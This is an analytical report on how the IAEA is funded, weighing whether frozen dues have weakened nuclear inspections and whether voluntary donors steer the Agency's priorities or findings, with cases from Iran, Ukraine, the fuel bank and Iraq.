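The Peaceful Uses Initiative, which the IAEA set up in 2010, raises extra money for technical assistance. It has paid for diagnostic equipment and training to help countries respond to disease outbreaks, among other projects. The United States promised $50 million over five years when the initiative began and renewed the promise in 2015. By November 2020 it had given $117 million and promised another $50 million through 2024. These promises were useful because they covered several years, but each depended on a new decision in Washington.

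### Paying for Iran and Ukraine

Voluntary money also pays for tasks that arise between budgets. The 2015 nuclear deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA had to check that Iran kept to the restrictions, and it had to rely on donors to pay for this work.

One argument for this arrangement is that only a few governments negotiated the deal with Iran, and other members could reasonably object to paying for an agreement they had no part in. But the deal was supposed to make every country safer, and the UN Security Council had endorsed it. It was lucky that enough governments wanted to pay for such an important task, because otherwise the Agency would have had to take money from its other work or do less monitoring in Iran.

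Donors can also expect results that the Agency cannot deliver. Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes a grant for monitoring Iran's nuclear commitments that runs until the end of 2025. The first expected outcome is "constrained ability for Iran to develop nuclear weapons". IAEA inspectors can report what Iran is doing and may deter cheating, but they cannot stop the government from enriching uranium. Grossi told the Board that, by March 2025, Iran had not implemented its commitments under the nuclear deal for four years.

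In Ukraine, donors pay for equipment that helps keep nuclear plants safe during the war. By March 2025 the Agency had arranged 108 deliveries of safety, security and medical supplies worth more than €15.6 million. Thirty countries and the European Union had contributed, and Grossi asked for €22 million to continue the full programme.

Contributions for Ukraine fell by €23.2 million between 2023 and 2024, accounting for more than two thirds of the total fall in voluntary income. The need for safety equipment did not fall with them. Donors had not necessarily lost interest, since some may have paid for several years at once.

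### The case for voluntary money and the case against it

The aid to Ukraine is also the best example of how quickly the Agency can use voluntary money. It arranged 31 of the deliveries between the Board's meetings in November 2024 and March 2025. Changing the regular budget usually takes much longer and requires a two-thirds majority even at a special session of the General Conference.

Voluntary contributions also bring in money from governments that would not agree to higher dues for everyone. Atoms4Food, the Agency's programme for using nuclear techniques in agriculture, had attracted almost €9 million in pledges by March 2025, two thirds of it from Japan. Japan could support the programme without persuading China or Brazil that food projects deserved a larger share of the regular budget.

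How much of this money is additional depends on what governments would do if they could not contribute voluntarily. If members had paid all €156.2 million of the 2024 extrabudgetary money through dues, the United States would have saved about €24 million and Japan about €15 million. China would have paid €21 million more and Germany €6 million more. The largest donors therefore pay extra under the present system, which suggests that they value choosing what to support and when to stop. Governments that give little also have a financial reason to keep it. Given how members vote on budgets, most of the €156.2 million would probably disappear if it had to be paid through dues.

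The main disadvantage of voluntary money is that the Secretariat cannot plan far ahead. It had €94 million to allot from the Nuclear Security Fund in 2020, €23 million in 2021, €20 million in 2022, €48 million in 2023 and €28 million in 2024. The Secretariat carried money over between years, so spending rose gradually from about €15 million in the pandemic year of 2020 to €33 million in 2024. Staffing is harder to adjust. The Agency employed more people with extrabudgetary money in 2024, and it can keep them only if donors continue to pay.

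The Nuclear Security Fund can have plenty of money and still be unable to pay for what its staff and the receiving countries consider most urgent. At the end of 2024 it had €67 million in reserve, about two years of spending at that year's rate. Yet there were nuclear security projects that the Agency had presented to donors but could not start. The Agency said donor conditions prevented it from using existing contributions for them.

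Donors also create work for the Secretariat, which has built internal dashboards to track their money. Each of the Fund's 38 donors in 2024 could have its own agreement, purposes and deadlines. Collecting a similar sum through dues would not require a separate negotiation with each government, although some reporting would be necessary under any system, and donors are entitled to know what they paid for.

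Programmes can also stop growing, or close, when donors lose interest. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Fellowship Programme supports women studying for nuclear careers. By March 2025 it had helped 760 students and graduates from 121 countries and had chosen 200 people in its latest round. Although nobody had decided that the programme was failing or that the nuclear industry had enough women, Grossi told the Board that the programme urgently needed more contributions to keep accepting new candidates.

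Donors could reduce several of these problems without giving more. If they loosened their conditions, the Secretariat could move money from a late project to one that was ready to start, and one report could serve several donors. If they promised money for several years, the Secretariat could hire staff with more confidence. Loosely earmarked contributions to the Nuclear Security Fund did increase in 2024, but €3.9 million would cover only six weeks of the Fund's spending.

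## Judging whether the money is enough for nuclear inspections

Carlson and Tilemann argue that governments cut the IAEA's funds "just as demands for services were increasing". They attribute the growing demand to a larger membership and to difficult inspections such as those in Iraq and Iran. If they are right, the Agency should have less to spend on each task, and its inspections should eventually suffer. The drop in spending per task is fairly easy to confirm. The evidence that inspections have suffered as a result is weaker, and the most serious gaps in inspections today have other causes.

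### Budget and workload

Between 2014 and 2025 the regular budget rose by 26%, from €349.8 million to €442.1 million, while consumer prices in the euro area rose by about 29%. Mayhew and Kirsten put safeguards at 39% of the draft 2024–2025 budget, the same share as now. The safeguards figures in the table are estimates based on that share in every year. They are in 2025 prices, using the IAEA's forecast of 2% annual inflation for 2026 and 2027.

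| Year | Verification budget, 2025 prices | States with safeguards | Facilities and other locations | Checks in the field | Days in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €176m | | | | |
| Late 2010s | | 183 | 1,314 | 3,011 | 13,612 |
| 2023 | €172m | 189 | over 1,300 | over 3,000 | over 14,000 |
| 2024 | €172m | 190 | over 1,300 | over 3,000 | |
| 2025 | €172m | 191 | | nearly 3,000 | |
| 2027, draft | €166m | | | | |

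The row for the late 2010s comes from an undated IAEA factsheet on the American Nuclear Society's website. The factsheet appears to date from then, based on the number of agreements it lists. The workload figures for 2023 and 2024 are the IAEA's own. Those for 2025 are from a video the IAEA showed at a conference in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

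In real terms, the verification budget has been almost flat, and the freeze will take it about 6% below its 2014 level by 2027. The number of places to inspect and the number of checks have hardly changed since the late 2010s, but the amount of nuclear material has grown. The IAEA measures this material in significant quantities, each of which the *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) describes as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive device. The factsheet from the late 2010s gives a total of 212,814, and the Agency has reported increases since.

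Dividing the 2026 verification budget of €171.4 million by that older total gives about €805 per significant quantity. The true figure must be lower because there is more material now. If the amount has grown by a tenth, for example, the figure is about €730. Since the real budget has been flat while the amount of material has grown each year, real spending per significant quantity must have fallen.

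But the ratio is a poor measure of how well the IAEA inspects. It gives eight kilograms of plutonium the same weight as ten tonnes of natural uranium, because each is one significant quantity, although the Agency aims to detect a diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months and allows a year for natural uranium. Much of the growth in nuclear material is also spent fuel accumulating at existing sites. Another sealed cask in a store that inspectors already visit adds little work, while a new enrichment plant adds a great deal. Spending per unit could therefore fall for years while inspections remained effective, so a falling ratio is a reason to examine how the Agency is coping but isn't enough to show that inspections have suffered.

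Days in the field include travel and rest, so the total can rise without any increase in inspection work. In 2021, inspectors spent 2,136 of their field days in quarantine because of the pandemic.

An IAEA brochure, probably from 2024 or 2025, describes a core group of "over 275 inspectors". If they share 14,000 days in the field equally, each spends about 51 days a year away. They also have to prepare inspections, evaluate the results and write reports. The group is small for more than 1,300 places, though without earlier staff numbers it is unclear whether it has shrunk.

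### Why the budget limits the number of inspectors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the pressures on safeguards in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024). Its staff interviewed IAEA officials in Vienna and 29 other people, including American officials, representatives of eight US nuclear laboratories and sites, officials from seven other member countries, and former IAEA officials. They also read IAEA documents and 34 studies. They sorted what they found into five kinds of pressure:

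- limited resources
- the growth of nuclear power
- new types of nuclear facility
- dangerous or difficult working environments
- political and economic conditions in particular countries

The GAO attributes the shortage of money to zero real growth and unexpected inflation. IAEA officials told the GAO that the budget lost 11% of its purchasing power between July 2021 and October 2022. Electricity for the safeguards laboratory outside Vienna cost more than twice as much as the year before. The Agency estimated that it needed a 9.9% price adjustment for 2023 to maintain zero real growth, but members approved 4.9%. Verification's share of the shortfall was about €8 million a year.

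Voluntary money can't directly make up for this, because the IAEA does not allow it to be spent on inspections or inspectors' salaries. Officials explained that donors might stop giving, so the Agency cannot rely on them for its core work. The number of inspectors therefore depends on a regular budget that does not grow. If we assume that an inspector costs €150,000 a year, €8 million would pay for 53 of them, or almost a fifth of the core group.

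This limit is somewhat flexible. Members could give verification more than 39% of the regular budget, although the programmes that lost money would have defenders. The Secretariat could also ask donors to pay for more of the instruments and computers that the regular budget now covers, and spend the dues this frees up on inspectors. In 2022 the United States alone gave $30.7 million in cash and kind for safeguards, equal to 19% of what the regular budget provided for them. The Agency already uses gifts this way to some extent, but the more it does so, the more its inspectors depend on equipment that donors may not replace.

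The GAO has good evidence of how the IAEA's budget works but weaker evidence of how much harm it does. IAEA officials are well placed to know what they cannot afford, but they also have an interest in describing a shortage. Many of the outsiders the GAO interviewed work on technology or policy that supports safeguards, and the American mission in Vienna arranged the meetings with other governments. The GAO warned that the interviews represent only the views of the people interviewed. It also set out to identify what could affect safeguards, not to measure whether inspections have become less likely to detect cheating.

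### What the ceiling may have improved

Supporters of the ceiling can point to many ways the IAEA has learned to do the same work with fewer visits. Since the late 1990s, some cameras, seals and radiation detectors have sent their data straight to the Agency's offices, so inspectors no longer have to collect it. By the late 2010s, the IAEA was monitoring 137 facilities remotely, about a tenth of the places under safeguards. The early savings were modest; in 2010 the Agency estimated them at 277 person-days of inspection.

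Newer methods save more of the inspectors' time. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes several:

- Software reviews surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and picks out what an inspector should look at.
- Inspectors can check a new type of seal on the spot, where they used to send seals back to Vienna.
- A laser system guards a whole storage area, so inspectors do not have to seal each cask.
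- A floating robot examines spent fuel under water, which shortens inspectors' visits and reduces their exposure to radiation.

Better planning probably matters more than any single device. Since the early 2000s the Agency has used "integrated safeguards" in states where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work. To reach that finding, it needs an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The finding gives the Agency more confidence in the state as a whole, so it can inspect declared sites less often. At some nuclear power plants, for example, it could replace quarterly checks on spent fuel with yearly ones.

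The Agency has also refined how it decides what to inspect. Its staff work out how each state could get the material for a weapon, such as by diverting declared fuel, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They estimate how long each route would take and set stricter detection goals for routes that are quick or involve sensitive material. They then choose inspections and other checks to meet those goals. By mid-2025 the Agency had applied the refined method to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of field checks stayed the same or fell.

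This seems a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, since a state with a large enrichment plant deserves more attention than one with a small research reactor. But it doesn't prove that the lower number is enough. The IAEA writes that the limited effect on field work was consistent with the need to stay within the safeguards department's existing resources. An outsider cannot easily tell how far the staff based their goals on risk and how far on what the department could afford.

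It is also hard to know how much the budget ceiling contributed to the IAEA's use of new methods. The ceiling probably made the Agency keener to adopt them, but cameras, software and satellite images have become cheaper and better everywhere, and the Agency would presumably have used them with a larger budget too. Donors also developed many of the new methods at their own expense. A German programme supplied software for hand-held detectors, and Sweden and Finland helped test the robot.

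Relying on donors can also be slow. In 2007 the IAEA proposed a system to check cylinders of uranium at enrichment plants without an inspector present. After American laboratories had developed the analysis methods, it formally asked the United States for a prototype in 2013 and received one in February 2022. Some of that time was spent on ordinary research, and a larger IAEA budget might not have shortened it much.

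The savings the IAEA reports do little to offset the freeze. If verification accounts for 39% of the €4.4 million in savings reported for 2026–2027, its share is less than €1 million a year. By 2027, the freeze will have reduced the real value of the verification budget by nearly €7 million.

### Why the savings may not continue

Integrated safeguards can produce a large saving only once in each state. The Agency used them in 69 states in 2022 and 70 in 2023, and JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, counted 71 in 2024. Countries with big nuclear industries, including Japan, Canada, Germany and South Korea, already have them. Of the four states that qualified in 2023 but did not yet have them, only the United Arab Emirates had nuclear power plants. The others were Lesotho, Nicaragua and Paraguay, where there is very little inspection to cut. More than 60 other states have additional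 protocols but are waiting for the Agency to finish its evaluation, and most have little nuclear industry.

The new methods also need equipment that wears out. In June 2025 the safeguards department had about 55,600 items in use, which had cost more than €259 million. If they last ten years on average, the Agency has to spend about €26 million a year to replace them, before inflation. That lifetime is only an assumption, but the Agency itself expects the cost of replacing its present equipment to exceed past funding from the late 2020s. The regular budget for 2026 contains only €1.0 million of capital for verification.

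Postponing replacements is tempting because a camera usually still works a year after it was due to be replaced. But when many devices wear out at the same time, the Agency has to find a lot of money at once or send inspectors to do what the devices did. Sending inspectors would be particularly difficult because the budget also limits how many there are.

The IAEA will also have more to inspect. According to American documents cited by the GAO, 10 to 12 countries are expected to start using nuclear power by 2035. Some are considering small or otherwise unusual reactors, but the IAEA developed most of its inspection methods for large conventional ones. Reactors that use molten salt as fuel, for example, have no solid fuel rods to count. Japan is building a plant that makes fuel containing plutonium, and Finland and Sweden are preparing underground stores for spent fuel. Inspectors cannot measure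 the spent fuel after a store closes, so the records and monitoring must be accurate from the start.

Designers can reduce the extra work by leaving space for cameras and seals in a reactor's design, which is much cheaper than rebuilding the reactor later. But the IAEA must first pay for staff to advise them, years before the plant opens.

### Signs of a shortage

In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), the GAO found that the IAEA had no system for measuring how well it could detect secret nuclear activities, and warned that many inspectors would soon retire. The Agency now has performance targets for each state under its refined planning method, and committees review whether staff carried out the planned work. The results would be the best evidence of whether the budget is sufficient, but they go to senior managers in the safeguards department, and other people have to rely on less direct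 signs.

| Sign | Recent evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards conclusion for a state | 15 of 190 states in 2024 | Outdated agreements that limit the Agency's rights |
| Failures of equipment in the field | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses in 2024–2025 | No shortage so far |
| Equipment that inspectors request but do not get | None in 2024–2025 | No shortage so far |
| Delayed replacement of equipment | €8.4 million without funding in 2026 | Lack of money |
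| New inspectors | 11 finished training in 2024–2025 | Unclear without the number who left |
| Debts for past staff costs | Net liabilities of €124.9 million in the regular budget fund at the end of 2024 | Lack of money set aside |

The IAEA's current performance suggests that underfunding has not yet done serious damage. Its inspectors got the equipment they asked for, and it worked. The 15 states without a conclusion all had an old form of agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. Under that agreement, the IAEA has no right to carry out some of its normal checks, however many inspectors it has.

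Most signs of a lack of money concern the future. For example, the cost of health insurance for retired staff doesn't stop inspections today, but as the bills arrive, they will have to be paid from the same member states' dues that fund salaries.

Vacancies could give an earlier warning. New inspectors take a six-month course, and the 11 who finished it in the year to June 2025 were equal to 4% of the core group. Another 11 started in March 2025. That intake can keep numbers steady if about 11 inspectors leave each year, but not if twice as many do, and replacing an experienced inspector takes longer than the six-month course. A government testing the case for more money could ask how many inspector posts there are, how many are empty and how long they stay empty. Total salary spending is a poor substitute, because it rises when donors pay for staff who are not inspectors.

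The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Carlson and Tilemann's. The ceiling has left the Agency with little room for new work and has pushed costs into later years, but it has probably not yet weakened ordinary inspections much. The freeze and the cash shortage could change that fairly quickly, since some of the figures above predate the full effect of either.

### Lack of money and lack of access

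The largest current inspection failure is in Iran, and a lack of money did not cause it. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks began (IAEA 2025). It later missed its goal of checking highly enriched uranium every month because it could not reach the material. It resumed some work, but Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that all field verification in Iran had stopped again in February.

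The Agency also needed information that only Iran could provide. In November 2025 it reminded Iran that the country's safeguards agreement required a report on the damaged facilities and their material (IAEA, 2026). Seven months later, inspectors still could not visit the sites affected by the war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). In September, Iran rejected demands for routine inspections as "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

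As a result, the Agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, as the EU noted with "grave concern" in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Before the war, in 2023, Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which the IAEA said had seriously affected its work, especially at enrichment plants. With a larger budget, the IAEA could have trained replacements, but Iran could have refused them too.

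In Ukraine, too, the IAEA could not check some of the declared material, because of wartime conditions outside the Ukrainian government's control. The Agency used cameras and other remote equipment at some sites that inspectors could not easily reach. Spending on equipment before a crisis can therefore preserve some knowledge when inspectors lose access, as long as the equipment survives and its data still reaches the Agency.

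A simple test is whether a missing inspection would have taken place if the Agency had had more money. In Iran, more money would almost certainly have made no difference. Losing access may save money for a while, because inspectors stop travelling there and can work elsewhere. The slight fall in field checks in 2025, from over 3,000 to nearly 3,000, may reflect the loss of access and is not evidence of underfunding.

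The figures for 2026 will be harder to interpret, because the Agency lost access in Iran in the same year it nearly ran out of cash. It would be more useful to compare planned and completed inspections in countries that let inspectors in, such as Japan and Canada. If the Agency cancelled or postponed many visits there, lack of money would be the most likely reason.

The IAEA will also need more money if Iran lets its inspectors back in. The inspectors would have to find out what happened to the highly enriched uranium, examine damaged buildings and replace lost equipment, in addition to their normal work. The frozen budget leaves few people to spare for this, and the IAEA could not use donations to pay for more inspectors.

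## Judging whether donors steer the agency

The rule against spending gifts on inspections protects the IAEA if donors stop paying and prevents governments from buying inspections of their rivals. Most of the Agency's other work has no such protection. Carlson and Tilemann warn that gifts could give donors "disproportionate influence" over its priorities and activities, but they give no example. Testing their claim requires knowing what would have happened without the money, which is much harder to establish than who paid.

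### What counts as influence

Donor influence occurs when money, or the threat of losing it, leads the agency to act differently than its members would jointly have chosen. By this definition, a large payer is not exercising donor influence when it gets its way in the Board by persuading other governments or by finding 12 votes to block a budget, because a poor country could do the same.

What the members would have chosen together is hypothetical, so whether a donor steered the Agency depends on the alternative one assumes. Suppose a government gives €10 million for guarding radioactive sources in hospitals. If the alternative was no gift, the Agency would have had €10 million less and guarded fewer sources, so the gift paid for extra work and took nothing away. But if the members had received the same €10 million without conditions, and would have voted €3 million for guarding sources and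 €7 million for cancer treatment, then the donor steered €7 million from cancer treatment to guarding sources.

Donors naturally prefer the first comparison, and critics prefer the second. The second measures influence better, but the first is more useful for deciding whether members should refuse the gift, since they may sensibly prefer receiving €10 million that the donor steers to receiving nothing.

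Influence over priorities differs from influence over findings. A donor influences priorities if its money changes which work the Agency does, where, or how soon. It influences findings if its money changes what the Agency concludes, for example about whether a state has declared all its nuclear material. An agency with skewed priorities can still be honest and useful, but a single bought finding would give every inspected state a reason to reject the Agency's other findings. The two can overlap. If donors pay for extra satellite images of one country but not another, analysts can find more there even when they treat the evidence fairly.

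### The argument and the replies to it

The case that donors steer the IAEA rests on four claims:

1. The Agency needs the donor's money.
2. It cannot replace that money quickly.
3. The Secretariat adjusts its work to keep the money.
4. The result differs from what the members would jointly have chosen.

All four have to be true of the same donor and the same piece of work, which is a fairly demanding standard.

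The Agency depends on voluntary contributions more for some programmes than for others. A donor to verification accused of steering the Agency can reply that its money only adds to work the members have agreed on and already fund. That reply is weak for nuclear security, because the 2026 plan relies on donors for 85% of the money and there would be little agreed work to add to without them.

The agency has other sources of money, but whether they could make up for the loss of a donor depends on which donor leaves. The table uses the 2024 accounts to show how much more all the other donors would have had to give to replace one that stopped giving.

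| Donor that stops | Extrabudgetary money lost, € million | Increase needed from all other donors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 62.8 | 67% |
| Japan | 27.4 | 21% |
| Australia | 9.6 | 7% |
| United Kingdom | 9.1 | 6% |
| China | 2.3 | 1.5% |

Only the United States, and perhaps Japan, could seriously damage the IAEA by withdrawing voluntary contributions. Carlson and Tilemann call China a "significant player" in extrabudgetary funding, but it gave only 1% of the total in 2024, so its leverage comes almost entirely from its dues. Together, the United States and China owe 44% of the IAEA's dues, close to their 42% share of the United Nations regular budget reported in GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026).

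It is hard to observe the Secretariat adjusting its work to please a donor, because officials can guess what the donor wants without being asked. The Board does approve the programme, including the unfunded activities, so a donor cannot simply buy work that members have rejected. But the Board cannot make anyone pay for an activity, and in 2024 donors gave only 64% of what the unfunded activities in the draft plan would have cost. If all of that money went to planned work, donors in effect chose which roughly two thirds of those activities went ahead.

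Donors and members may also want the same thing, in which case donors have not steered the agency. Few governments would openly object to keeping Ukraine's reactors safe, for example. The best evidence that their wishes differ is the large reserve in the Nuclear Security Fund, which staff could not spend on other projects because of donors' conditions. Some of the money was presumably for later stages of work already under way, but members would probably have released part of it if they had been free to do so.

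### Who controls earmarked money at the United Nations

Donors did not always have this much choice. In *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, the political scientist Erin Graham (2024) traces the change through the UN's funding rules. The early technical assistance programmes took voluntary money but prohibited earmarks, so governments decided how much to give, and bodies in which every member had a say decided how to spend it. From the 1960s, UN programmes relaxed the rule because countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden were offering extra money for particular purposes.

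According to Graham, these countries wanted to supplement the general funds so that the UN could do more, not to take control away from the members. Decades later, other donors used the same rules to replace general contributions with earmarked ones and to constrain the UN's work. By 2021, donors were earmarking 61% of the UN system's $60 billion and nearly 80% of the contributions to its development work. Graham described the result as an "increasingly bilateral United Nations" in an earlier article, *Money and multilateralism*.

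This is historical research into rules and how governments used them, so it doesn't estimate how many projects would have been different. It does establish that equal votes give countries less influence when the governing body doesn't control the money. The problem is smaller overall at the IAEA. In 2024, extrabudgetary contributions made up about 23% of the combined total from dues, the Technical Cooperation Fund and extrabudgetary contributions. Even if donors had earmarked all of that 23%, the earmarked share would have been far below the UN's 61%.

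Nuclear security is much closer to the UN pattern. Donors tightly earmarked 91% of their contributions to the Nuclear Security Fund in 2024. If they earmark the €43.0 million in the 2026 plan at the same rate, they will decide the purpose of about 78% of the programme's money, nearly the same share as in UN development work.

Reversing the change is difficult. In 2018 UN members adopted a Funding Compact under which donors were to give more flexible money in return for greater transparency and efficiency. Graham reports that unrestricted money has since fallen as a share of voluntary funding, and she expects any move away from earmarks would probably reduce the total. Humanitarian donors have had a similar experience. Under the 2016 Grand Bargain, described in the Lowy Institute's *The donor dependency trap in multilateral finance*, donors were to leave at least 30% of their money unearmarked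 or only loosely earmarked. By 2025 the agreement had more than 70 signatories, who controlled 95% of the world's humanitarian spending, but it had not produced a lasting shift.

### Does spending follow need or donors?

A donor can attach conditions to its money without moving an agency far from its purpose. Thorvaldsdottir, Patz and Goetz (2018), in *What Drives Expenditure Allocation in IOs?*, tested this for the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the International Organization for Migration (IOM). They compared each organisation's annual spending in each country with the number of refugees there and with donors' interests.

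To measure donors' interests, they multiplied each donor's share of an organisation's contributions by an indicator of how much the donor cared about the receiving country. The indicator was geographical distance in one version and the donor's own aid to that country in another. In 2015, for example, the United States provided 37.5% of UNHCR's contributions, so they multiplied its distance from each receiving country by 0.375. They also controlled for the receiving country's income, population and level of democracy, for lasting differences between countries, and for events that affected all countries in a given year.

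A 10% increase in refugees in a country was associated with an increase of roughly 3% to 6% in UNHCR's spending there. The combined interests of all donors had a statistically significant effect in only one of the four UNHCR tests. IOM mostly carries out projects for particular donors. Its spending had no clear link to refugee numbers, and the interests of Japan, France and the United Kingdom seemed to matter more.

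Individual donors could still have an effect at UNHCR. Over 1973–2013, a one-standard-deviation increase in the American score based on aid was associated with about 50% more spending in the median country, or almost $800,000. From 1999 the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. A larger American share was associated with more spending in distant countries over the full period, but in nearby ones after 1999. Either American priorities changed or distance is a poor measure of them.

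These results come from a conference draft and do not show why UNHCR's spending followed refugees. Staff may have resisted donors, or donors may have wanted to help where the refugees were. Still, tight donor conditions do not seem to be enough to keep spending from following refugees. UNHCR depends on voluntary money, and Forced Migration Review reports that only 9% of governments' contributions were unearmarked in 2022.

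This is mildly reassuring for the IAEA. If a refugee agency funded by voluntary contributions can allocate aid according to need, an inspectorate funded by membership dues should find it easier to do the same. But need is harder to check independently in the IAEA's case, because the agency itself judges how much inspection a country needs, whereas outsiders can count refugees. A similar test would compare the field days spent in each state with its nuclear material and facilities, then check whether donors' interests explain the remaining differences. The published totals for field days are not detailed enough for this test.

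### The price of control

Conditions can also make the work worse or more expensive. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compares projects that had at least some earmarked money with projects that had none, allowing for country, sector and year. It covers 7,571 projects that five development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. The largest of the five organisations is the World Bank, whose own evaluators rate how well it designed and supervised each project on a scale from 1 to 6.

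Evaluators rated the World Bank's work 0.06 points lower on earmarked projects, equivalent to one project in 17 dropping by a full grade. Supervising these projects cost about 1.5 times as much. Donors might have chosen harder projects for political reasons, so to isolate the effect of earmarking, the researchers also used the fact that some types of loan attract far more earmarked money than others. The results pointed the same way.

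The evidence for a loss of quality is weaker than the evidence for the extra cost. The loss appeared in ratings of the Bank's own performance, but not in ratings of what the projects achieved. Of the other four organisations, only the African Development Bank had a statistically significant loss, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development had a small difference in the opposite direction.

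Heinzel and colleagues measured the drawbacks of donor control, which is not quite the same as measuring donor influence. They explain these drawbacks by the time staff spend on reports for donors and their reduced freedom to adapt a project. That explanation should apply to IAEA training courses and equipment deliveries, but it applies less well to inspections, since donors cannot pay for them.

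The extra cost of supervising earmarked projects can nevertheless affect how members' dues are spent. Suppose supervising an ordinary IAEA project costs 7% of its value and an earmarked one costs 1.5 times as much, or 10.5%. If the Agency charges donors 7%, the regular budget must cover the remaining €35,000 for every €1 million. On the €156.2 million of extrabudgetary money in 2024, that would come to €5.5 million, three quarters of what the regular budget provides for nuclear security. The percentages are illustrative, but the EU has complained about a gap of this kind.

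Heinzel and colleagues also found that earmarked money mostly came on top of core funding, which stayed fairly stable. This seems to contradict Graham's account of earmarks as a substitute for core funding. Both could be right, because core funding might have grown if donors had been unable to earmark, which Heinzel and colleagues don't rule out. That is a serious possibility at the IAEA, where some governments held down dues and then gave voluntarily.

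### Newer research on donors' choices

Domestic politics affects what donors fund. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) summarises a study of earmarked funding from 37 donor countries between 1990 and 2020. Governments that included far-right parties spent about 30% less on international organisations than other governments did. They tended to give less to UNHCR, which protects refugees, and more to IOM, which manages migration more broadly. When they funded UNHCR, they were more likely to pay for returning migrants to their home countries.

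The organisations' mandates limited these choices. A UN agency could not run a project for some nationalities or religions and exclude others, so some governments used their own aid programmes instead. The IAEA's mandate offers similar protection, and no competing agency has the legal authority to carry out its inspections. But in nuclear security, a donor can often send equipment or trainers directly to another country, so the IAEA has more reason to accept a donor's terms there than in safeguards.

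Governments also provide staff as well as money. Reinsberg and Heinzel (2026), in *Siloes of influence*, introduce a set of studies on how states use funding and staff to increase their control. They conclude that earmarks and programmes for placing governments' own nationals are dividing organisations into separate areas of influence. At the IAEA, the closest equivalents are cost-free experts and the national support programmes for safeguards. The rule on gifts should keep lent staff out of the inspectorate, so the main danger is probably that the Agency gets good tools for problems that interest its donors and waits longer for tools for other problems.

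### The fuel bank

The IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for nuclear power plants, is the best example of a donor putting a large project on the Agency's agenda. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American foundation, offered $50 million towards a fuel bank, with financial backing from the investor Warren Buffett. Countries that lost their normal supply for political reasons could buy fuel from the bank, so they would have less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which can also make material for weapons.

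NTI's conditions were that the IAEA approve the bank and that governments contribute another $100 million in money or uranium. NTI allowed two years and later extended the deadline. The United States offered almost $50 million and the European Union up to €25 million, with smaller sums from Norway, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait. By March 2009 the governments had pledged enough.

Many developing countries suspected that the bank was a step towards denying them enrichment technology, and in June 2009 the Board did not approve the plan. The Board approved it in December 2010, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions, on terms that left countries free to develop their own enrichment. Kazakhstan agreed to host the bank, and the uranium arrived in 2019, 13 years after the offer.

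NTI clearly influenced the Agency's priorities. The idea of an international fuel supply was decades old, and Director General ElBaradei supported it, but the money and the deadline made governments act. NTI, which had no vote, put up a third of the initial $150 million and drew in the rest. If members had received the money without conditions, many would surely have preferred to spend it on technical cooperation. The sum exceeds today's annual target for the Technical Cooperation Fund.

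On the other hand, the Board made a real decision. It delayed the project, and the terms protected what the objectors cared about most. Donors paid for the bank, so it did not take money from the regular budget. The members consented to a project that they probably would not have started. A serious complaint would have to be about the years of attention the Secretariat and the Board gave it, or about later costs that donors might decline to cover.

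### The growth of nuclear security work

Nuclear security also grew through voluntary contributions with the Board's approval, but donors have continuous influence there. The programme receives 1.7% of the regular budget for 2026 but makes up 6.6% of the plan when all funding sources are counted.

The difference between these percentages measures how far gifts would change the balance of the Agency's work if donors paid for everything in the plan. It overstates how much donors steer the Agency to the extent that members leave nuclear security out of the regular budget because they expect donors to pay for it. If donors stopped giving, members might give nuclear security a larger share of the regular budget, although they have so far resisted this.

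Most of the help goes to states that ask for it, so it would be wrong to conclude that donors imposed the programme on unwilling countries. Donors have more influence over which requests come first and how quickly the programme grows. One could test this by comparing the requests that staff considered urgent with the projects that donors funded. If donors repeatedly passed over urgent requests from countries of little political interest to them, there would be a strong case that they steer the agency.

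### Findings that large payers did not want

The best-known test of the IAEA's independence came in Iraq. The United States, which paid about a quarter of the Agency's dues, was arguing that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of this. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that Iraq had probably not intended certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

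Vice President Dick Cheney publicly said that ElBaradei was wrong, and the United States and its allies invaded later that month. The American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards found no revived nuclear programme. If the threat of losing American money could reliably change a finding, it should have changed ElBaradei's, because few findings mattered more to the US government.

Washington also did not punish the Agency through the budget. The same administration supported the increase in dues that members agreed on in 2003. It later tried to deny ElBaradei a third term but gave up in 2005 for lack of support. A state that funds the Agency may therefore have its best chance of influencing findings through the choice of Director General. In a 2009 cable released by WikiLeaks, American diplomats reported that Amano, ElBaradei's successor, had assured them that he supported the United States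 on every key strategic decision, including on Iran. The cable does not establish that any finding was false, but it is a reason to look at more than budgets when judging donor influence.

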